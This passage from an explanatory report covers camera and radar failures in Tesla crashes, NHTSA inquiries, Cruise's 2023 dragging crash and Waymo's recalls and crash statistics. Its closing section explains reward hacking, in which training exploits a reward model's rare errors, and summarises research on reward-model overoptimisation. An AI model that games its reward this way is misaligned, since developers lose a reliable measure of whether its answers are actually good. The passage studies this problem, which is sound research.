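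Musk argued more broadly, in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, that because humans drive with eyes and brains, cameras and neural networks are the only way to a general solution. Human drivers show that sight can be enough for driving, but that is no reason to leave out a sensor that works when sight fails. A dazzled driver also usually knows it and slows down. Jalopnik replies that fog, glare and dust have little effect on radar or lidar. This is broadly right for radar, but fog and dust also scatter lidar's light pulses.

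Neither side has published the most useful comparison, which would test the same cars on the same roads with the radar on and then off. Tesla may have some evidence of this kind. In July 2026 NHTSA demanded the test records, emails and data behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company had handed over earlier. The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek thinks it "almost certainly" contains an analysis of hazards that radar catches and cameras miss, but Electrek has not seen it, and the title alone is weak evidence of its contents.

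### Parked police cars and fire engines

In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit stopped emergency vehicles while on Autopilot. It covered about 765,000 cars and began with 11 crashes at scenes with warning lights, flares or cones, according to Digital Trends. Another crash happened the same month near Orlando, where a Tesla hit a Florida Highway Patrol car and narrowly missed the officer, who had pulled over to help another driver (AP's *Tesla on part-automated drive system slams into police car*).

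Tesla had begun removing radar only three months earlier, so most of the cars in the first 11 crashes probably had it. This is some of the best evidence for Musk's side, or at least evidence that the radar Tesla had been using did not help much. A parked fire engine gives the same kind of radar echo as a bridge or a sign. The scene is also hard for a camera, because a fire engine parked at an angle across a lane, with cones and people around it, looks little like the traffic a car normally follows.

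The flashing lights may make detection harder still. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Fujitsu tested object detectors on vehicles with their emergency lights on and found that the confidence scores fluctuated as the lights flashed, sometimes falling below the detection threshold. They named the effect PaniCar. If a light flashes four times a second and the detector finds the vehicle only during the dark half of each flash, a camera taking 30 frames a second gets at most four consecutive frames in which the vehicle is detected. Tracking software that requires five consecutive detections would never confirm the vehicle. The experiments didn't show that this effect caused any of the Tesla crashes, and nobody outside Tesla knows how its software handles intermittent detections.

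In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls were not enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall through a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching the steering feature on and off, added checks, and let the car suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. These changes address the driver's behavior and do not help a car detect a fire engine. They make sense if Level 2 software will always miss some obstacles, but then they depend entirely on whether alerts make people watch the road.

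In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the recall remedy, an over-the-air update, was adequate. It cited crashes in cars that already had the update and its own tests of such cars. An over-the-air update can reach nearly every car in a recall, so a high completion rate shows only that the cars received it.

### When the camera cannot see

If glare hides a stopped car, the detector's output may be the same as on an empty road. The system therefore needs a separate check on whether the image is good enough to trust. Tesla built such a check when it switched to cameras alone, and NHTSA has been investigating the check since October 2024.

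The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver assistance feature for city streets and motorways. The first phase, PE24031, began with four crashes. In one, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian, and the other three involved Model 3s, with one alleged injury, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. By then it included nine crashes, still with one death, and the number of vehicles covered had risen from 2.4 million to 3,203,754.

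The alleged defect is that FSD fails to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver, which is different from failing to detect an obstacle. In Tesla's answers, NHTSA found further crashes in similar conditions where the warning came late or not at all. In each of them, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its crash report seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work the next day on an update to improve its degradation detector. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

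#### How early a warning has to come

A driver who takes *t* seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

to stop from speed *v* with deceleration *a*. At 70 mph, with 2.5 seconds to respond and hard braking at 7 m/s², that is 78 metres plus 70, or 148 metres in all. The warning must come at least 4.7 seconds before the obstacle. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it came immediately before the impact, if at all.

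If fog hides everything beyond 100 metres, a warning given when an obstacle appears comes too late at 70 mph, even for an alert driver. The car would already have to be travelling at about 53 mph or less, so the software has to respond to the fog before any obstacle is visible. This matters even more for Tesla's driverless taxis, which can't hand control to a driver.

NHTSA's questions of July 2026 suggest that Tesla's visibility check is itself a classifier with a threshold. The agency asked about two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", requesting each one's threshold, its counts of true and false positives and negatives, and the number of images of fog, glare and dust in its training data. Such a classifier can be brittle for the same reasons as any other. False alarms are also a problem, because a driver who gets a warning on every sunny evening will soon ignore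 it.

In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked why. Too many false alarms would be a good reason, but a silent yellow message does little to alert a driver who is looking elsewhere. The agency also asked Tesla for every change since April 2023 intended to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes reduced true detections. This is the same threshold problem as in the street scene at the start, and here it applies to 3.2 million cars.

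On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a breakthrough it called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the software uses raw readings from the camera sensor, before the usual processing turns them into a picture for people. This could recover detail in very bright areas, provided the sensor hasn't reached its limit. It could do much less about fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA wants to know which cars have the feature and whether it would have helped in the crashes.

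Tesla's publicity has also given drivers reason to trust the system in these conditions. The company posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In reply to a post with a video describing FSD's problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA listed 15 such examples and asked Tesla whether each implied more capability than the system has.

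Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including the one on "Radar Saves Us" (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The case is an engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency either closes a case or presses for a recall. No recall or closure was known by late 2026, so the case appears to be open.

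### An overturned lorry near Naples

On 31 May 2026 a lorry left Interstate 75 near Naples, Florida, came back onto the road and overturned, blocking two lanes. Jonathan Garcia Arias, aged 25, stopped his BMW and got out to help the driver. A 2023 Tesla Model 3 carrying five young men then hit Arias and the underside of the lorry. Arias and two of the Tesla's passengers, aged 18 and 19, died. The other three men in the car, including the 20-year-old driver, were seriously injured. This account comes from UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*, which draws on the Florida Highway Patrol and on Electrek's reading of the federal crash report.

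The crash clearly resembles those in Williston and Delray Beach. Training images probably contain few undersides of lorries, and the classifiers in Alcorn's experiments usually failed on vehicles in odd positions, though those networks were much older. At 71 mph, the speed in Tesla's report, a car braking hard needs 72 metres, or 2.3 seconds' notice, to stop. A missed detection would be a natural explanation for the crash, but the public evidence doesn't establish that one occurred.

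That evidence is mainly the automation status in Tesla's report, "Verified Engaged", which means that the company confirmed from the car's data that Autopilot or FSD had been active. Carmakers must report a crash if a Level 2 feature was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. UA.News says in one passage that the system was active "for 30 seconds before the collision", which is a stronger claim than the rule supports. At 71 mph a car travels about 950 metres in 30 seconds, and a driver could switch the system off at any point in that distance.

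The label also doesn't distinguish Autopilot from FSD, or show whether the car detected the lorry, whether it braked, or whether the driver was pressing the accelerator. The 71 mph may be a reading from before the crash rather than the speed at impact. Tesla withheld the entries most likely to resolve these questions, the software version and the description of the crash, as confidential business information.

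Tesla did the same after another fatal crash in Naples, on 30 September, in which a Model X left the road and hit a traffic-light pole. It also withheld whether that road met the system's operating conditions, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida*. Tesla told NHTSA that it has video, telemetry and the event data recorder from the crash. Regulators can therefore demand much of the evidence, but outsiders cannot check the regulators' conclusions.

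### Asleep at Fairfield

The evidence that automation was in use is weaker for the crash near Fairfield, California, late on 13 October 2026. Highway patrol officers had closed four lanes of Interstate 80 with flares and cones while investigating a fatal collision. A Tesla drove into the closure at freeway speed and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The Tesla's 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep and that FSD was driving (CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*).

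The driver's statement was the only evidence that FSD was on, as UA.News notes in *Tesla crashes into police car in California, two officers injured*. The highway patrol had not named the model or the software version, and the car's logs had not yet confirmed or refuted his claim. The video shows the impact but not whether the driver or FSD was steering.

If he is right, the driving software did not respond to the cones, the flares or the patrol car, and the driver monitor did not wake him or stop the car in time. Since 2024 Tesla's main monitor has been a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. Digital Trends notes that, according to Tesla's manual, this monitoring does not work in poor light, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. The crash happened shortly before midnight, so the cabin camera may have had the same trouble with poor light as the cameras facing the road.

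In 2025, Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, had written to Tesla with a related concern about a feature that would suggest FSD to drivers the car presumed to be drowsy. She worried that the car would be recommending a system that needs constant supervision to people who might not be able to supervise it. Nobody has reported that the Fairfield driver received such a suggestion.

If he is wrong, this was a sleeping driver in a car under manual control, and the main technical question would be why automatic emergency braking did not prevent the crash. People also drive into patrol cars without automation. In 2024 an off-duty police officer's Tesla hit one at another crash scene on the same freeway in Fairfield, with no report of automation, and the highway patrol arrested him on suspicion of driving under the influence (KTVU's *Oakland police officer arrested on DUI after allegedly crashing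 Tesla*). A list of Teslas that have hit police cars therefore can't show that Autopilot or FSD makes such crashes more common.

| | Naples, 31 May | Naples, 30 September | Fairfield, 13 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that automation was on | Tesla's telemetry | Tesla's telemetry | Driver's statement |
| Autopilot or FSD? | Not public | Not public | FSD, according to the driver |
| Speed | 71 mph, before the crash | 39 mph, before the crash | "Freeway speed" |
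| Software version | Tesla withheld it | Tesla withheld it | Police have not given it |

### What crash reports can and cannot show

Electrek counted 264 crashes in Tesla's driver-assistance reports for September 2026, the highest monthly figure in the data. It counted 4,669 crashes since 2019, of which 69 were fatal. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further cases from November, whose records are also redacted.

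It is hard to judge risk from these numbers without the distance driven. They could rise because the software got worse, more people used it, or Tesla filed a backlog of reports. The May crash in Naples appeared only in the September batch, more than three months late, although Tesla had submitted it as a five-day notice. By October 2025, NHTSA had already opened an audit of Tesla reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

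Comparisons between manufacturers are also unreliable. Tesla learned of the September crash in Naples from its telemetry, and a company whose cars send back less data will hear of fewer crashes and report fewer. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for crashes in poor visibility, and the agency believes that some went unreported as a result.

In its July letter, NHTSA asked for the monthly mileage of Tesla's cars in each driving mode, which would supply the missing denominator. A fair comparison with manual driving would still have to account for road type, weather, and the times when a driver took over just in time.

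### Benavides v. Tesla

Lawsuits can uncover evidence missing from the public reports, though not always easily. Tesla told the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* that certain data from the crash did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it. The judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

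The crash happened in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was badly hurt.

In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, in the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash. It put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled.

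The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three things:

- a geofence, which uses the car's location to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

Only the third depends on detecting obstacles better. The first two closely match what the NTSB recommended to Tesla in 2017, after the Williston crash and two years before McGee's.

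Tesla says McGee deserves all the blame. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports the company. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the safety features, and the Chamber says no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It argues that Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when it was made, and that the three technologies were not then standard. It also argues that ordinary buyers would not have expected a car to overrule a driver who was steering and accelerating, and that braking for objects beside the road would have caused more false stops, risking collisions from behind. Finally, the Chamber argues that carmakers may offer no safety features if offering one makes them liable for leaving out others.

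The argument about the accelerator is strong against the third technology, which would have had to override McGee's pressing the pedal, but weaker against a geofence. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, McGee would have known he was steering and might have left the phone where it was. Whether he would have is the central question about causation. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, says he thought he could attend to his phone because he believed Autopilot would prevent a crash, and it blames Tesla's marketing for that belief. The Chamber responds that everybody knew drivers had to stay ready to intervene, and that a manufacturer has no duty to warn of obvious risks.

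In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is pending.

The Chamber wants that court to reject the punitive award even if it upholds liability, arguing that Florida law bars such damages when a product met industry standards. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want a reversal or, failing that, a cap on punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the cap would cut the punitive award from $200 million to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million.

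## 2023–2026: Driverless taxis and the comparison with human drivers

All the Teslas described so far had someone in the driver's seat whose job was to catch the car's mistakes. A driverless taxi has no such person, so its software has to detect that something has gone wrong and stop somewhere safe. Remote staff can help with a puzzling scene, but some hazards develop faster than they can connect. A driverless taxi's crash record is also easier to interpret than a supervised car's, because it reflects the software, the sensors and the company running them without depending on how well a driver steps in.

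In 2023 two companies ran driverless taxis in San Francisco: Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM).

### The Cruise collision, 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. The Nissan's driver fled, and the woman survived with severe injuries.

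Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause, and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review its dealings with regulators. Exponent's report is heavily redacted, and Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the two reviews.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | Software predicts that the woman will cross the car's lane; car keeps accelerating |
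| −4.8 | Predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | Software loses track of her, then classifies her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | Software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | Car hits her at 18.6 mph; software classifies the collision as a side impact |
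| 1.78 | Car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | Car starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | Software detects a slipping wheel and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | Car stops after dragging her about 20 feet |

The first impact is easier to excuse than what followed. At 18.4 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 4.8 metres to stop, and this one had 6.6. That left about 0.2 seconds to react, too little for a person. Exponent found that the car could have avoided the woman by braking at once, but its software took half a second to command braking. Koopman's stronger criticism is of the car's acceleration in the seconds before impact. It more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Some drivers would have slowed down on seeing a person stranded in the next lane.

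The dragging began when Cruise's software mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled the car out of traffic, to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. With a person under the wheels, the car should have stayed still. The car's own body blocked the lidar's view of the area by the bumper, and the software had by then lost track of the woman. Her lower legs stayed in a side camera's view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

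As in Tempe, engineers had made the car's behaviour depend on a classification that turned out to be wrong. A rule that the car must stay put after any collision until a person has checked the scene would have protected her, even with the same classifier. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. The drawback of such a rule is that stationary robotaxis block traffic. San Francisco had complained about this, and Koopman suspects that the criticism influenced the design.

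#### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise's conduct over the following days was a separate failure. When Cruise met regulators on 3 October, more than 100 employees, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging. City officials saw the full video and discussed it. At the meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), there were problems with the internet connection, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Journalists saw a version of the video that ended at impact. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA.

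The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of that omission, as Cruise acknowledged. On 2 November the company recalled 950 vehicles, but the recall could fix only the software. Koopman thinks the handling of the disclosure, more than the collision, was the main reason operations had to stop. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise later cut 24% of its workforce.

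### Waymo's recalls

Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so it can finish a repair before it files the recall. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* counted four recalls in two years by the end of 2025. The first two, in 2024, followed collisions with a towed pickup and a utility pole. Waymo issued four more recalls in 2026.

| Filed | What the cars did | Type of error | Vehicles | Remedy |
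|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Detection or response | 1,212 | Software update, complete by December 2024 |
| December 2025 | Stopped for school buses, then set off too early | Rule-following | Nearly 3,000 in NHTSA's later inquiry | Software update |
| May 2026 | Slowed for a flooded road, then drove in | Response to a detected hazard | 3,791 | Limits on weather and roads, while Waymo developed a fix |
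| June 2026 | Entered closed freeway construction zones at speed | Detection, or priority between hazards | 3,871 | Freeway driving restricted, then a software update |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept going | Unclear | 4,488 | No freeway driving, while Waymo develops a fix |
| November 2026 | Moved off after losing sight of an officer directing traffic | Tracking or memory | 4,488 | Software update, complete by 6 November |

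The collisions with chains and gates come closest to a plain perception failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. In the report, Waymo blamed how its software detected or responded to the barriers, but did not distinguish between the two.

Waymo's cars had detected the school buses they passed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus and then went on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In San Antonio, an unoccupied car slowed for water on a flooded 40 mph road and then drove into it (IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026)). The software had also detected a hazard there, but it either misjudged the water or responded wrongly.

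Some Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones because they did not recognise the closure, and others because they gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard, according to the filing quoted in *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones*. Thirteen incidents had occurred, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026).

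The recall over hand signals has the most in common with earlier crashes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an enthusiast site's account of the filing, describes a car that stopped when an officer told it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a collision. Uber's software had discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, and Cruise's had lost track of a woman who was still within a few feet. In each case, the software stopped using information it already had that would have helped. Carmakers can build in such memory, as they did in the production cars that remembered a traffic sign after researchers covered it.

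### Crash rates against human drivers

A driverless car can fail in these odd ways and still crash less often than human drivers do. Waymo publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with police crash records for human drivers in the same areas. By June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
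| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The top row is based on three crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. Assuming the human rate is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo staff have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently applying it to 56.7 million miles, but the newer figures are the company's own.

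The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report scrapes that human drivers would not normally report to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which biases the comparison against Waymo.

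That left 64 Waymo crashes, 68% fewer than the about 203 expected at the human rate (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Waymo had 81% fewer crashes with nonfatal injuries (68% to 89%). Its cars rear-ended another vehicle in two of the two-vehicle crashes, a rate 91% lower than for human drivers.

The weak point is the judgement about which crashes a reasonable person would report, because it relies on descriptions written by the companies. Among incidents from all companies that the researchers coded as not reportable, 16% had some police involvement. If the same share held for Waymo's driverless cars, adding those incidents would bring Waymo's total to about 113 crashes, and its crash rate would still be 44% below that of human drivers.

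*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares types of crash, which doesn't require mileage data, so it can include other companies. In rear-end crashes above a set severity, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. Human drivers hit and are hit equally often in such crashes. This agrees with the IIHS result, though it can't show how often driverless cars crash.

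### Which human drivers?

The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the human baseline. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes, and adds an allowance for unreported injuries. Teoh and colleagues used unadjusted police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's rate in the city, 0.67, is 90% below the first baseline but only 47% below the second. The second comparison is unfair to Waymo because its rate counts every alleged injury. Waymo looks safer either way, but the headline percentage is much less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

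The average human baseline includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. It is the right baseline for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace today's traffic, but beating it does not show that the software drives as well as a careful person. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child harder. That may be true of a human driving at 17 mph, but a careful one might have been going slower beside double-parked cars at drop-off time. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

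Newer cars crash less, so part of the gap could come from the vehicles. Insurance data suggest this part is small. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison that the reinsurer Swiss Re made with Waymo, using claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

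Empty cars matter more, because nearly half the Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody in them, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang found that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash causes injury. Waymo replies that its count of airbag deployments doesn't depend on having passengers, and that count shows the same 82% reduction.

The most serious limitation is the mix of roads. Both comparisons leave out freeways, and Waymo's cities have little snow. Analysts have objected that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). A low crash rate on city streets is no evidence of how the cars handle closed freeway lanes, which led to two of the 2026 recalls.

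Waymo's record does not carry over to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco and found that Waymo's crash rate was below the human rate, while Cruise's was well above it.

### The miles needed to show a low death rate

Deaths are rare enough that even a large fleet takes years to produce useful evidence. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out the minimum in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If deaths occur at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is

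P(no deaths) = e^(−*rn*)

Americans die on the roads at about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse, it must drive so far without a death that a fleet at the human rate would have had at most a 5% chance of doing the same:

*n* = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost meet the requirement, but the calculation assumes no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to 578 million. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

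The 1.09 figure is an average over all American roads. On the city roads in the IIHS study, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles were in a fatal crash per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet no better than human drivers would average 1.1 such crashes over 50 million miles and have a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's record of none from 2021 to 2024 is therefore weak evidence that its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

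At the same human rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's three crashes with serious injury or death include any fatal ones it has confirmed from police reports. If at most one of the three was fatal, luck would be an unlikely explanation for the low number. If all three were fatal, a fleet with the human rate would still have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time.

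All these calculations assume a constant rate, although Waymo keeps changing the software. Its total includes miles driven by versions that no longer exist.

### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can't take over. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The inquiry does not involve an alleged crash.

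Little is known about the Cybercab's safety record. Human drivers in Austin had 1.42 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS data, so by the method above the Cybercabs would need to drive about 2.1 million miles without an injury crash to show a lower rate. Outsiders can check this only if Tesla publishes the mileage. Teoh and colleagues had to limit their comparison to Waymo because other companies release little or no mileage data.

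### One fault in every car

A low crash rate is a reason to worry less about brittleness, because if strange failures were injuring many people on city streets, the injuries would already appear in Waymo's figures. Most of the incidents behind its recalls hurt nobody. But it is hard to tell from an average whether failures happen one at a time or all together.

Suppose a storm floods the road in front of 100 cars. If human drivers each have an independent 10% chance of driving into the water, about ten will, and there will almost never be more than 20. If the cars all run the same software, and there is a 10% chance that it has a fault that makes them drive in, then either none will or all 100 will. The expected number is ten in both cases, but only the fleet could overwhelm the emergency services in one night. Waymo had a milder version of this problem in December 2025, when power cuts in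 San Francisco stopped its cars in traffic and caused gridlock.

Shared software also makes repairs quicker to distribute. Waymo applied its first restrictions on flooded roads to the whole fleet on the day of the San Antonio incident, whereas human drivers don't automatically learn from one another's crashes. Developing a proper repair takes longer. The first collision with a chain or gate in NHTSA's report happened in December 2022, and the software that Waymo credits with the fix came out 23 months later.

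Some software updates have not stopped the failures they were meant to fix. Waymo said that an update in November 2025 had fixed how its cars behave around school buses, but Austin's school district reported at least five more violations. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, and most of the violations it was examining had happened after the update (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Waymo started updating its software for construction zones in June 2026, yet AutoSpies counts 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. One explanation is that each update covers the situations engineers already know about and does less for slightly different ones. Similarly, extra training on one set of objects in strange poses barely helped AlexNet with others of the same kind.

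Waymo is planning to enter more cities, including Detroit, where its cars will have to drive in snow. Its existing crash rate can't show how well the software will drive there. In November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, although the company had reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

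## 2016–2026: Whether classifier failures tell us anything about alignment

When a Waymo car drives into a closed lane, engineers know what it should have done and can keep changing the software until the car does that. Alignment researchers worry about a different failure, in which a system is good at its task but pursues something its developers did not intend. They disagree about whether brittle classifiers are an early sign of that problem or have little to do with it.

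*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed both distribution shift and reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted the score to measure. According to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), the 2016 paper leans towards accidents in machine-learning systems. An accident can come from a model that misreads its surroundings or from one that follows a badly chosen objective, so the 2016 paper did not need to draw a sharp line between them.

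FAR.AI, a research non-profit, made a stronger claim in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most plans for aligning a powerful system use a second learned model, a helper, to train or check it. Such a plan may fail if the main system can exploit the helper's mistakes, even if those mistakes are rare. FAR.AI's researchers rated this risk high for systems trained against a learned model of human preferences, and low to medium for systems trained to imitate people, because imitation creates little pressure to find the helper's mistakes. They call these ratings subjective.

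### How training finds a reward model's mistakes

The helper in the high-risk case is a reward model, a learned model that scores another model's outputs. To build one, a company shows people pairs of answers, records which they prefer, and trains a model to predict their choices. The company then trains a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The score of any answer has two parts:

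reward model's score = true quality + error

Training uses only the total, so it favours an answer with a large positive error as readily as a good one.

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is bad, but a reward model scores it above any good answer. A developer who checks 100 random answers has less than a 10% chance of finding a bad one, and the fault hardly affects the model's average accuracy. But a program that uses the same model to keep the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers selects for this mistake, and has a 63% chance of keeping a bad answer. With 5,000 answers, the chance is over 99%.

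An attacker who looks for adversarial examples also searches for inputs that a model scores wrongly, but the attacker wants the mistakes, whereas the developer wants good answers and often finds them. Picking the best of many random answers exploits only mistakes common enough to appear in the sample, and the image attacks of 2013 found far rarer ones. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model step by step towards higher scores, can move further from ordinary answers than random sampling does.

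### A score that rises and then falls

The best-known measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of those labels. They then optimised language models against a proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

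They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. To measure how far either had moved the language model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = E[ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))]

Here π₀(*y*) is the probability that the original model gives the answer *y*, π(*y*) is the probability after optimisation, and E is the average over answers from the optimised model. If nothing has changed, KL is zero. With *d* = √KL, the gold reward followed these curves:

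- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β come from fitting each curve to the data. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first and β how strongly it bends down later. For best-of-*n*, the divergence depends only on the number of answers:

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

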